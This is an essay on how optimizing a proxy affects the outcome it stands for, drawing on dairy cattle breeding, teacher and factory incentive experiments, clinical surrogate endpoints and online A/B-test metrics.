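Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of American Holstein cows rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. Over the same period, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) could separate the effects of breeding from those of changes in farming because the University of Minnesota had kept a line of Holsteins unselected since 1964. Under the same management, a second line selected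 for milk followed the national trends in yield and time to conceive, while the unselected line stayed the same in both. The United States had no genetic evaluation of cows' fertility until 2003, so the breeding program did not measure fertility for almost all of this period.

The genetic correlation behind this decline is fairly weak. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (2022) cites a heritability of 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of eligible cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period, and a genetic correlation of −0.18 with protein yield. If protein yield has a heritability of 0.36 and the selection intensity is 1, the correlated response is a loss of only about 0.02 standard deviations per generation, but these losses add up when selection continues in the same direction for 40 years.

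Ma and colleagues also found 198 genes with known fertility functions in parts of the genome that selection had changed. Variants in these regions that raised milk yield tended to lower pregnancy rate, and this pattern was stronger than across the genome as a whole. They attribute part of the fertility decline to hitchhiking, in which a variant becomes more common because it lies close to a favored one on the same chromosome. If the two variants have no causal connection, changing the milk gene directly would not affect fertility, even though selecting for milk yield lowers it.

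Another cause may have been selection for body shape. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* (2018) points out that breeders also favored angular cows because they thought such cows looked like good milk producers. Angular cows carry less fat, and low fat reserves harm health and fertility.

Fertility recovered once breeders began to select for it. *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* (2018) reports that breeding values for daughter pregnancy rate had improved over the previous 15 years, partly because economic indexes, which combine several traits into one score, had begun to include fertility. Genomic selection, which estimates breeding values from DNA, began in 2008 and was especially useful for traits with low heritability. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole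 and colleagues, 2016) reports rapid genetic improvement in fertility and lifespan after genomic selection was introduced.

Better genes explain only part of the recovery. Actual pregnancy rates have risen more than their genetic component since 2000, and *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* (2021) attributes much of the improvement to management, including programs that schedule insemination. Outside the United States, the breeding index for Norwegian Red cattle had included fertility for decades, and the breed's fertility stayed roughly constant between 1985 and 2005 while cattle fertility declined globally. Other differences between breeds and countries could have contributed.

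Breeders can improve both milk yield and fertility despite a genetic correlation of −0.18 between them. Suppose breeders know every breeding value exactly and measure both traits in standard deviations of breeding value. At a selection intensity of 1, selecting on yield alone raises yield by 1 and lowers fertility by 0.18. An index that gives fertility half as much weight as yield raises yield by 0.88, which is 12% less, and raises fertility by 0.31. The herd was therefore not on the Pareto frontier, even though selecting for milk alone made fertility worse. In practice, breeding values for fertility are much less certain, so actual gains are smaller.

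### How long the predictions hold

The formula predicts one generation at a time, and selection can change the genetic correlation it relies on. A gene's contribution to the covariance between two traits is proportional to f(1 − f), where f is the frequency of one of its two variants. Ma and colleagues found that one variant of a marker in ADGRG2, a gene associated with male infertility, fell in frequency from 0.99 in the 1964 cattle to 0.39 in recent cows. At the new frequency, any effects of this gene contribute 24 times as much to the covariance as before. A rare variant can therefore have almost no influence on the starting correlation and a large influence later, as can rare exploits among a language model's answers.

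When breeders select for two traits together, gene variants that improve both tend to become common, and once nearly every animal has them, they no longer contribute to the correlation between the traits. Variants that improve one trait and harm the other can persist, which makes the remaining correlation more negative. Variants of DGAT1, the gene with the best-established effects on milk production, have changed little in frequency since the mid-1980s. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the gene's opposing effects on fat yield and on milk and protein yields.

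The acquisition and allocation model allows a reversal in another way. If selection raises average A from 10 to 15 in the first row of the model's table and nothing else changes, the same differences in allocation shift more resources. The second term therefore grows from 1.09 to 2.34, slightly exceeding the first term, which is 2.25. Average Q has risen from 5 to 7.5 by then, but the correlation has turned negative, and further selection on M would begin to lower Q.

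Such changes can be slow. Milk yield and fertility in Holsteins both changed at a nearly constant rate for 40 years, even though selection affected about 40% of the genome. *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility* reports a similarly steady result in ducks. After 11 generations, the selected trait had risen by 4.36, against a predicted 4.00. Two correlated traits had risen by 4.45 and 2.79, against predictions of 4.53 and 2.60, and a third by 1.57, against 1.08. The predictions used genetic correlations from the original population, but they also used records from each new generation, which made them easier to get right than a forecast of all 11 generations made at the start.

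## Field experiments: paying people for one result and checking others

Unlike cows under a breeder's selection rule, teachers and factory workers can respond to a bonus. A randomized experiment can directly measure how a bonus affects results it doesn't reward, but explaining those effects requires further evidence, such as attendance records, lesson content and answers to unfamiliar types of question.

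### Teacher bonuses in India and Kenya

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports an experiment in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 randomly chosen schools, teachers could earn bonuses for their own students' progress. In another 100, all the teachers in a school earned the same bonus, based on the school's average progress. The remaining 100 had no bonuses. The program paid 500 rupees (about $11) for each percentage point that average mathematics and language scores rose beyond a minimum gain, which was 5% in the first year. The typical bonus was about 3% of a teacher's annual salary. The researchers also tested students in science and social studies, which did not count toward the bonus.

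After two years, students in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics than students in the comparison schools and 0.17 higher in language. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies. (A gain of 0.1 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) The spillover to science and social studies was therefore benign, and the gain in social studies was as large as the gain in language.

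*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) evaluated a two-year program in Kenya that offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools, chosen at random from 100. A Dutch charity awarded the prizes to the schools with the best or most improved results in the district's exams. The prizes were goods such as suits and tea sets, each worth between 21% and 43% of a teacher's monthly salary. The charity also gave students its own exams, which did not count toward the prizes. In the second year, students in the prize schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on the district exams but 0.02 lower on the charity's exams, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

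The charity's second-year exams in Kenya covered English and mathematics, as the district exams did, so the Kenyan result concerns whether gains carried over to another test of the same subjects, whereas the Indian researchers tested other subjects. The Kenyan estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the charity's exams runs from about −0.14 to 0.11, so the true effect could be almost as large as the gain in science in India. The difference between the effects on the two sets of exams is not statistically significant.

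### Coaching for the test

Much of the Kenyan improvement did not require students to learn more. The prize formula gave students who missed an exam a very low score, so schools could raise their scores by getting more students to sit it. Participation rose by seven percentage points, and Glewwe and colleagues calculated that this produced about two-thirds of the gain in formula scores. The dropout rate didn't change, so the extra candidates were students already enrolled.

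The type of question also mattered. In the first year, the charity's exams were multiple choice, like nearly all the district exams, and the estimated effect was about 0.05 standard deviations on both. In the second year, the charity switched mainly to fill-in-the-blank questions, and the effect on its exams disappeared. Students in prize schools did improve on the harder multiple-choice questions that remained in the English test, where teachers' advice never to leave an answer blank would have helped. After the program ended, the prize schools lost their advantage on the formula.

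The Indian tests included several checks for this kind of gaming. About 30% of the questions tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way, while the rest followed the format of textbook exercises. Students in the bonus schools improved on both kinds, and the gains did not differ significantly. In the second year, they gained 4.3 percentage points on questions that had appeared in earlier tests and 3.9 points on new ones. Their gains were also similar on multiple-choice questions (4.2 points) and questions that required them to write an answer (3.7 points).

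These gaps should have been much larger if teachers had mainly drilled old questions or taught students how to guess. Glewwe and colleagues still thought test technique might explain some of the Indian results, including those in science and social studies, because some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple choice. Students made similar gains on written answers, which makes this explanation less likely, but that comparison covers only mathematics and language.

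### What the teachers did differently

More teaching effort could be a shared cause of better results in every subject, but teachers did not increase their effort in the most obvious way, by coming to work more often. Observers who made unannounced visits to the Indian schools found 25% of teachers absent in the bonus schools and 23% in the comparison schools, which is not a significant difference. They also found teachers actively teaching equally often in both groups. In Kenya, too, the prizes had no measurable effect on attendance.

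When interviewers asked the Indian teachers what they had done during the year, the differences were much larger:

| Activity that teachers reported | Bonus schools | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Special preparation for the final tests | 64% | 32% |
| Extra homework | 42% | 20% |
| Practice tests | 30% | 14% |
| Extra classes outside school hours | 16% | 5% |

Teachers' reports of their own work can be unreliable. In Kenya, 75% of teachers in prize schools said they had assigned more homework because of the program, but students' reports showed no difference in homework between prize schools and the others. The Indian evidence is somewhat stronger, because interviewers asked teachers in both groups the same questions and did not suggest answers. The students of teachers who reported extra classes also made larger gains. Observers visited during the school day, so they would have missed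 these classes. They would also have missed practice tests held shortly before the final exams.

Extra classes add hours to the timetable, which could explain how mathematics improved without taking time from science. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also point out that Indian teachers initially put in little effort, so a bonus had more room to increase total effort. They add that preparing for exams may not differ much from ordinary good teaching in India, where exams are central to schooling. Practice tests may also help students remember material that the tests don't cover.

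None of this shows that mathematics and science are complements for teachers. If they were, rewarding mathematics should have led teachers to put more effort into science too. Records of how long each class spent on science and what it studied would help test this. If science scores rose with no change in science lessons, a more likely explanation would be that students had become better at reading and arithmetic.

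### School sanctions in Florida and Chicago

Two studies of American school policies provide further evidence, although neither policy assigned schools at random. In *Building on the Basics*, an earlier version of their Florida study, Winters, Greene and Trivitt (2008) used the scores of about 150,000 fifth-grade students. An F brought a school public embarrassment, and a second F within four years allowed its students to leave with vouchers. The year after the grades were given, students in F schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.09 higher in both reading and science than students in D schools, after adjusting for the points that determined each school's grade.

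A critic in the Fordham Institute's *Narrowing Rhetoric* called this a simple correlation that could not support causal claims, and said that science had followed a similar pattern in the comparison schools. The criticism seems too strong, because the estimate is the difference between F schools and D schools after adjustment, and a rise that both groups shared would not produce it. But the adjustment is weaker for science, because the students had not taken a science test the year before and the researchers had to use their earlier mathematics and reading scores instead.

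Under a policy Chicago introduced in 1996–97, students in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics to move up, and schools where few students met national norms in reading could eventually lose their staff. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared fourth- and eighth-grade students before and after the change. Scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in reading. In science and social studies, which had no stakes, they rose by 0.08 and 0.05.

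| Program | Results with stakes | Results without stakes |
|---|---|---|
| India, after two years | Mathematics +0.27, language +0.17 | Science +0.11, social studies +0.18 |
| Kenya, second year | District exams +0.14 | Charity's exams −0.02 |
| Florida, after one year | Mathematics +0.17, reading +0.09 | Science +0.09 |
| Chicago, after one or two years | Mathematics +0.23, reading +0.17 | Science +0.08, social studies +0.05 |

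Jacob concluded that Chicago's teachers had shifted attention away from science and social studies, while Winters and colleagues found no sign in Florida that the policy had crowded out science. Science scores rose in both places, so the researchers differed more in their interpretation than in the direction of the change they found. A smaller rise in science doesn't by itself show that teachers neglected it. If each point students gain in mathematics helps them gain only half a point in science, science scores will rise more slowly than mathematics scores even when science lessons stay the same.

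Better evidence for a shift comes from Chicago's weakest students. In the higher-achieving schools, students who had previously scored below the 10th percentile gained about 0.18 standard deviations in mathematics and nothing in science, while students who had scored above the national median gained 0.21 in mathematics and 0.07 in science. We would expect this pattern if teachers used science time to help students at risk of repeating a year, although the weakest students might have learned less science for other reasons.

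Some of the rise in Chicago's science scores may have had nothing to do with the policy. For mathematics and reading, Jacob could check that scores in other Midwestern cities had not jumped at the same time. For science, he compared only successive groups of Chicago students, adjusting for their backgrounds. If science scores were already rising, the policy's true effect could be smaller than 0.08, or even negative.

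The gains in mathematics and reading were not entirely gains in general skill either. Chicago's students also took a lower-stakes state exam, and their scores on it did not rise comparably. On the high-stakes mathematics test, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills such as computation, but by only 1.7 points for estimation, interpreting data and solving word problems. In reading, students improved by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test but by 3.6 points on the first fifth, probably because they kept trying for longer. The science test belonged to the same series as the high-stakes tests, so better stamina might have raised science scores too. Schools also placed more students in special education, which could keep their scores out of the official results.

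### Did mathematics and reading help students learn science?

The researchers in India and Florida used similar methods to investigate why science scores improved. They first estimated how much higher science scores were in schools with the bonus or sanction. Then they repeated the calculation while holding each student's progress in mathematics and reading (or language) constant. If students learned more science only because they got better at reading and mathematics, the remaining difference should be close to zero.

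In Florida, the science gain fell from 0.087 standard deviations to 0.001. In India, the second-year gain fell to −0.05 in science and 0.01 in social studies. Muralidharan and Sundararaman concluded that the bonus schools had not taught these subjects differently, and that better mathematics and especially better language had raised the scores. Among students in the comparison schools, one standard deviation more progress than expected in language was associated with 0.40 more in science, and the same progress in mathematics with 0.23 more. Multiplying these figures by the average gains from the bonuses gives a predicted rise in science of about 0.13, close to the actual 0.11. The same calculation for social studies predicts 0.12, less than the actual 0.18.

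This method can't fully separate the measure as a cause from a shared cause, because nobody assigned progress in mathematics at random. To see why, return to the earlier example in which a regression predicts half a point of science for each point of mathematics. What remains after the adjustment is

remaining gain = gain in Q − 0.5 × gain in M

The table applies this to three ways of raising mathematics by 0.2 standard deviations.

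| What the school changes | Gain in M | Gain in Q | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics skill, which helps students learn science | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| General management, which helps both subjects equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Half general management, half drilling for the mathematics test | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The method counts against the idea that better management was the only change, since that would leave a gain of 0.1. (If the mathematics score measured management quality almost perfectly, the slope would be close to 1 and almost nothing would remain.) But the method gives the same result for a school that makes mathematics useful in science lessons and for one that combines better management with test drilling.

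The results on unfamiliar questions make heavy drilling a less plausible explanation in India, so the case for mathematics and language as causes is stronger there than in Florida. Winters and colleagues say that their method can't produce a true causal estimate, and they cite evidence that F schools made general changes, such as longer class periods and more time for teachers to plan together. A more direct experiment would be to give randomly chosen students a tutor who teaches only reading, leave the rest of their schooling unchanged, and test them in science.

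### Output and defects in Chinese factories

The clearest example of a harmful spillover comes from factories. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who made clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five firms in Fujian, in southeastern China. The researchers offered workers a bonus for each unit they produced above a target, worth about 40% of base pay. Managers counted units but inspected quality only lightly, and could not trace a faulty product to the person who made it. Unknown to the workers, the researchers hired inspectors who checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

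With the bonus, workers produced 16.2% more per hour, but the share of defective units rose by 72.4%. The average hides a large difference between two groups:

| Normal pay | Change in output | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Pay for each unit made | +3.7% | No significant change |

A 97% increase roughly doubles the defect rate. If one unit in 100 was defective before the bonus, about two would be afterwards, and the factory would still produce many more good units. The bonus harms quality, but whether it is bad for the firm depends on the cost of a defect.

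This is the multitask model's prediction when speed and care are substitutes. Workers on an hourly wage had the most room to increase their output, so Hong and colleagues argue that they were far from their personal limits before the experiment. Slack of this kind did not protect quality. The workers who already earned money for each unit barely changed their output, so their steady defect rate says little about what would have happened if the bonus had made them work much faster. (With the quadratic costs used earlier, a bonus would change both groups' effort equally. Hong and colleagues need extra assumptions about the cost of effort to predict a weaker response from the second group.)

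Other workplace experiments have often found no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think this may be because workers knew that someone could see the quality of their work. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and List chose tasks whose quality managers could observe, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. Hong and colleagues also cite a journal that paid referees to submit reports on time. The referees worked faster, and their recommendations to the editor, which carried their names, did not get worse, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. A quality missing from the bonus formula may still be partly rewarded if it affects a worker's reputation or chances of keeping the job.

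Paying for quantity can improve quality. *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) combined laboratory and field experiments in which workers did not know how well their employer could monitor them. Piece rates, which pay a fixed amount for each unit, led to more and better work than a fixed wage. The researchers propose that workers took the choice of piece rates as a sign that the employer was good at monitoring, and so expected careless work to have consequences.

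This doesn't fit neatly into any of the three benign structures. The reward changes what workers believe about the employer, and that belief gives them a reason to work carefully as well as to produce more. On this explanation, the improvement should fade if workers discover that nobody checks their work. The Chinese workers had little reason to form such a belief because they already knew how lightly their factories inspected quality.

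### Longer programs, larger rewards and other outcomes

Most of these results cover the first year or two of an incentive, when people may still be learning how to respond. In Kenya, some teachers did not realize until the first prize ceremony that absent students had lowered their school's score. The effect on the prize formula then grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, as did participation and test preparation. A study that stopped after one year would have missed much of the gaming. But benign spillovers can last. Some Indian schools kept individual bonuses for five years, and students who had spent all of primary school under them still scored higher in science and social studies.

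The size of the reward may also matter. The Chinese workers could earn much larger bonuses relative to their pay than the Indian teachers, but the two jobs differ in too many other ways to show what a larger bonus would do in a school. Muralidharan and Sundararaman warn that large bonuses could make undesirable responses more likely. A reward can also be too weak to be informative. They cite experiments in New York and Tennessee where bonuses for teachers had no effect on test scores, so there was no improvement that could have spilled over to anything else.

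Finally, researchers can find spillover only in the outcomes they record. Science and social studies, which are natural choices, are likely to benefit when reading and mathematics improve, because students need reading in both and mathematics in science. Winters and colleagues acknowledge that science may for this reason be an easy subject in which to find spillover, but Florida had no standardized tests in other low-stakes subjects. Art, sport and curiosity depend less on reading and mathematics and compete for the same school day, so they might have responded differently.

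## Clinical and online trials: when moving a stand-in moves the outcome

Doctors prescribe many drugs to change a measure that patients would not care about for its own sake, such as cholesterol level, because they believe it is a cause, or parent, of heart attacks and deaths. Large randomized trials have recorded both the measure and the outcome, so medicine has the largest record of what happens when people change a measure they think causes the goal.

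### Surrogate endpoints

A trial that waits for patients to fall ill or die can take many years and thousands of participants. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint to infer how a treatment affects the health outcome, which they call the true endpoint. *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points* (Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis, 2005) defines a surrogate endpoint as an indicator of a biological process that is available sooner, more cheaply or less invasively than the true endpoint. Here, the surrogate is M and the true endpoint is Q.

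Other statisticians had asked mainly for a strong correlation between the two. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which M is a surrogate for Q only if a test of whether the treatment affects M is also a valid test of whether it affects Q. The main condition for this is

risk of Q, given M and the treatment = risk of Q, given M

Among patients whose M has been the same so far, the treatment must make no further difference to Q. M must also carry some information about Q.

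Prentice's example was a trial of breast cancer screening that counts advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it rarely kill. Otherwise screening could save lives among women who are never diagnosed with advanced cancer, and the count would not reflect this. But the definition also has to be narrow enough that, among women diagnosed with advanced cancer, those who were screened are as likely to die as those who were not.

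Under this definition, a measure can be a surrogate when comparing some treatments but not others. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in comparisons of cholesterol drugs, which work by a different path.

### The surrogate paradox

Prentice's condition concerns whether a treatment has an effect, not whether the effect is good or bad. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed that a treatment can make the outcome worse even when it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome. They called this the surrogate paradox, and it can occur even with surrogates that meet several established criteria.

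The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013). The numbers here are invented, and higher values of M and Q are better.

- **Another path.** A drug raises M by 2, and each unit of M adds 1 to Q, but the drug also lowers Q by 3 in some other way. Q falls by 1.
- **A shared cause.** Suppose M = C + e1 and Q = 2C − 0.5M + e2, where C and e1 are independent and each have a variance of 1. Patients whose M is one unit higher have, on average, a Q that is half a unit higher, because a high M usually goes with a high C. A drug that raises M by 1 without changing C lowers Q by 0.5.
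- **A mismatch between patients.** Survival depends only on M, and is 50% when M is 0, 90% when M is 1 and 95% when M is 3. Every untreated patient has an M of 1. A drug raises M to 3 in half the patients and lowers it to 0 in the rest. Average M rises from 1 to 1.5, while survival falls from 90% to 72.5%.

When M and Q share a cause, changing M alone does harm only if M itself has a bad effect that the correlation hides. If M has no effect of its own, a drug that changes only M is useless rather than harmful. In the mismatch example, patients with the same M have the same chance of survival whether or not they took the drug, so Prentice's main condition holds, yet the paradox still occurs.

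*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox:

- Patients with a higher M tend to have a higher Q.
- At every level of M, the share of patients above that level is at least as large with the treatment as without it.
- Among patients with the same M, those who received the treatment do at least as well on Q as those who did not.

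To see why these are enough, suppose the untreated patients had the treated group's values of M but kept their own relation between M and Q. Their average Q couldn't fall, because M would shift upward and a higher M goes with a higher Q. If their relation between M and Q then changed to the treated group's, average Q still couldn't fall, because treated patients do at least as well at every M.

The mismatch example violates the condition on shares because the proportion of patients with an M above 0 drops from 100% to 50%. A harmful second path and the shared cause both violate the condition on patients with the same M. In the shared-cause example, a treated patient has a lower C than an untreated patient with the same M, and a Q that is lower by 1 on average.

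Researchers can check this last condition directly only if they have measured Q in treated patients, and by then they need a surrogate less. The conditions also concern groups, so a treatment that meets them may still harm some individuals. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes earlier work that put bounds on the proportion of patients whose surrogate improves while their outcome worsens.

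### Cholesterol and blood pressure

LDL cholesterol is the kind that builds up in artery walls, and statins lower it. *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol* (Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, 2010) pooled 26 randomized trials with about 170,000 participants. For each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL, major vascular events (heart attacks, coronary deaths, strokes and procedures to reopen or bypass coronary arteries) fell by 22% and deaths from all causes by 10%. Statins had no significant effect on cancer or on deaths from nonvascular causes.

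The benefit was also larger when LDL fell further. The table compares the pooled figure of 22% per mmol/L with yearly event rates in four of the trials that tested a statin against a control.

| Trial | Why it is of interest | Fall in LDL (mmol/L) | Fall in events predicted from LDL | Actual fall in events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSSS | Largest fall in LDL | 1.77 | 36% | 34% |
| HPS | Most participants | 1.29 | 27% | 28% |
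| GISSI-P | Smallest fall in LDL | 0.35 | 8% | 11% |
| AURORA | Patients on kidney dialysis | 0.99 | 22% | 2% |

These trials contributed to the pooled figure, so comparing them with it checks fit but doesn't test a prediction. AURORA fits badly. Across all 21 trials of this type, the differences that remained after accounting for LDL were small enough to be due to chance, but LDL may affect outcomes less in patients on dialysis than in others.

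Five further trials compared stronger statin treatment with weaker treatment. The stronger treatment lowered LDL by another 0.51 mmol/L and vascular events by another 15%. Within the range they studied, the researchers found no LDL level below which further lowering stopped helping.

*The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* describes trials in which ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors, which lower LDL in different ways from statins, also reduced cardiovascular events. This is good evidence that LDL is a parent of heart disease, because the drugs have little in common except their effect on LDL. Results from statins alone would be weaker evidence, since statins might have protected the heart by a path that doesn't involve LDL.

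The results for blood pressure are similar. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 trials with 344,716 participants. Lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 5 mm Hg reduced major cardiovascular events by about 10%. Every outcome improved, but by different amounts, with strokes and heart failure each falling by 13%, ischemic heart disease by 8% and cardiovascular deaths by 5%. Trials that lowered blood pressure more also reduced risk more.

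In the trials, treatment reduced risk by about the same proportion in people whose blood pressure started below 120 mm Hg as in people who started higher. A study that compared people with heart disease had found the lowest risk at around 130/75 mm Hg and more cardiovascular events below that, which made some doctors wary of treating people whose pressure was already normal. Existing illness can both lower blood pressure and make death more likely, so it could make low pressure look dangerous when it isn't. Adler and colleagues did not examine side effects, so their results can't settle whether everyone with normal pressure should take the drugs.

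### Three drugs or targets that failed

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave many of them drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress, and randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or take a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

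If extra beats and sudden death only shared a cause, such as damaged heart muscle, suppressing the beats would not have changed the death rate. The death rate more than doubled, so the drugs must have done harm in some other way. Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5. The trial's researchers did not know the mechanism. The results also could not show whether suppressing extra beats had a small benefit that the harm outweighed, or no benefit at all.

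The drug torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which is higher in people who have fewer heart attacks. The ILLUMINATE trial, published in 2007, tested it in 15,067 high-risk patients, all taking a statin. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%. Yet that group had 25% more major cardiovascular events than the patients on the statin alone, and 93 deaths compared with 59.

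Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. By a rough estimate from the pooled trials, the fall in LDL of about 0.5 mmol/L should have reduced events by about 12%, and the rise in blood pressure should have increased them by about as much. These effects nearly cancel, so most of the 25% increase in events probably came through another path.

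This calculation assumes that raising HDL doesn't prevent heart attacks, which may be correct. Dalcetrapib, a related drug, raised HDL by about 30% with little effect on LDL or blood pressure, and a large trial published in 2012 found no reduction in cardiovascular events. Torcetrapib therefore seems to have failed for two reasons. HDL is probably linked to heart disease mainly through shared causes, which would explain the missing benefit, and the drug's other effects would explain the harm.

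The ACCORD trial (2008) tested a stricter target for HbA1c, which doctors already used to measure a patient's average blood glucose over the previous few months. People with diabetes who have a high HbA1c tend to have more heart disease. Among 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes, half aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% and half for 7.0–7.9%. Within a year, the groups reached medians of 6.4% and 7.5%. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years, because 257 patients in the lower-target group had died, compared with 203 in the other. The lower-target group also had fewer nonfatal heart attacks, 186 compared with 235, so the treatment improved one outcome and worsened another.

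The target may have been too extreme. Lowering glucose from very high levels could be helpful and lowering it to near-normal levels harmful, which would be a case of extremal Goodhart. But the intensive group also took more drugs, gained more weight and had more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, any of which could have caused harm separately. In a later analysis of the trial, Riddle and colleagues (2010) found that the extra deaths occurred among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%, not among those who got closest to the target. This is only weak evidence against low average glucose as the cause, because patients who could not lower their HbA1c may have been sicker to begin with. ACCORD shows that pursuing the stricter target was harmful for these patients, but not whether the harm came from low glucose or the means of achieving it.

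### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial estimates one effect on M and one effect on Q. With many trials, researchers can plot each trial as a point and fit a line:

effect on Q = a + b × effect on M

The slope b is the extra change in Q that goes with each extra unit of change in M. The intercept a is the predicted effect on Q of a treatment that does not change M. Statisticians call this trial-level surrogacy. The statin analysis was similar, but assumed that a treatment with no effect on LDL would have no effect on vascular events.

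A correlation across patients can come from anything that differs between them, such as diet, age or existing illness. Random assignment roughly balances these factors between the treated and untreated groups, so apart from chance, each point on the plot shows only the effect of a treatment.

The trial-level slope therefore depends on what the treatments change. In the school example, where good management raises both mathematics and science scores, the slope across schools was 0.5. Experiments that changed only mathematics scores would give a slope of 0, and experiments that changed management would give a slope of 1. If every treatment works through a cause that M and Q share, M predicts Q well even if it does not cause Q.

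Other paths affect the slope only if they are related to the effect on M. Suppose M has a true effect of β on Q, and each treatment also has a direct effect d that bypasses M. Then

b = β + Cov(effect on M, d) / Var(effect on M)

If the direct effects are unrelated to how much the treatments change M, the slope equals β and the direct effects only scatter the points around the line. If drugs that change M more also have worse side effects, the slope is lower. For example, if β = 1 and side effects lower the outcome by 0.4 for each unit of change in M, the slope is 0.6. This understates the effect of M itself, but it is the right slope for predicting what another drug of the same kind will do.

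### Choosing proxies from online experiments

Few types of drug have more than a few dozen large trials, but technology companies may have hundreds or thousands of randomized experiments. In an A/B test, some users get a new version of a product and others keep the old one. Companies often care most about a slow outcome, such as whether people still use the service much later, but judge each test by a faster proxy, such as clicks or viewing time. Here the proxy is M and the slow outcome is Q.

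Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a method for choosing proxies and tried it on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system. They wanted the measured effect on the proxy to track the true effect on the long-term outcome, so they defined the quality of a proxy as the correlation between the two:

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on the proxy)

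Here r is the correlation across experiments between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the outcome. The noise is the chance error in the measured effect on the proxy, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of users.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has an r of 0.9, but its noise variance is eight times the variance of its true effects, so its quality is 0.9/3 = 0.30. Proxy B has an r of 0.4 and a noise ratio of 0.25, which gives a quality of 0.36, so B is better. With 100 times as many users, the noise ratios fall to 0.08 and 0.0025, and A is far better, at 0.87 compared with 0.40.

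Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three proxies, with weights that varied with the size of each test, and checked the result on tests they had not used to set the weights. The combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy and 0.28 for an earlier method of combining them. These are weak correlations. If effects are normally distributed around zero, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy and the long-term outcome move in the same direction in about 60% of tests, compared with 50% by chance. The proxy is more reliable in tests where it shows a large effect, and companies usually act only on statistically significant effects.

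### Noise that imitates a relationship

The true effects in these formulas are unknown, and substituting measured effects can be badly misleading because both measurements come from the same users. If the group that gets the new version happens to include more heavy users, clicks and purchases will both look higher, even if the new version does nothing. Across many tests, chance differences like this create a correlation between the measured effects that has nothing to do with the product changes.

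Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, worked out the size of the error. For experiments with n users, split evenly between two versions, the expected covariance is

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance between users

The last term is the covariance of the two metrics among users who have the same version. Noise therefore reintroduces the correlation between the metrics across users, which randomization was supposed to remove.

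This can reverse the sign. In Bibaut and colleagues' clickbait example, people who click more also tend to buy more, but making headlines more misleading can raise clicks and reduce purchases. With invented numbers, suppose true effects on clicks have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.3 with true effects on purchases, so the true slope is −0.3. Suppose also that in tests with a million users each, noise adds 1 to the variance and 0.5 to the covariance.

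| Users per test | Covariance of measured effects | Variance of measured effects on clicks | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 10 million | −0.25 | 1.1 | −0.23 |
| No noise | −0.30 | 1.0 | −0.30 |

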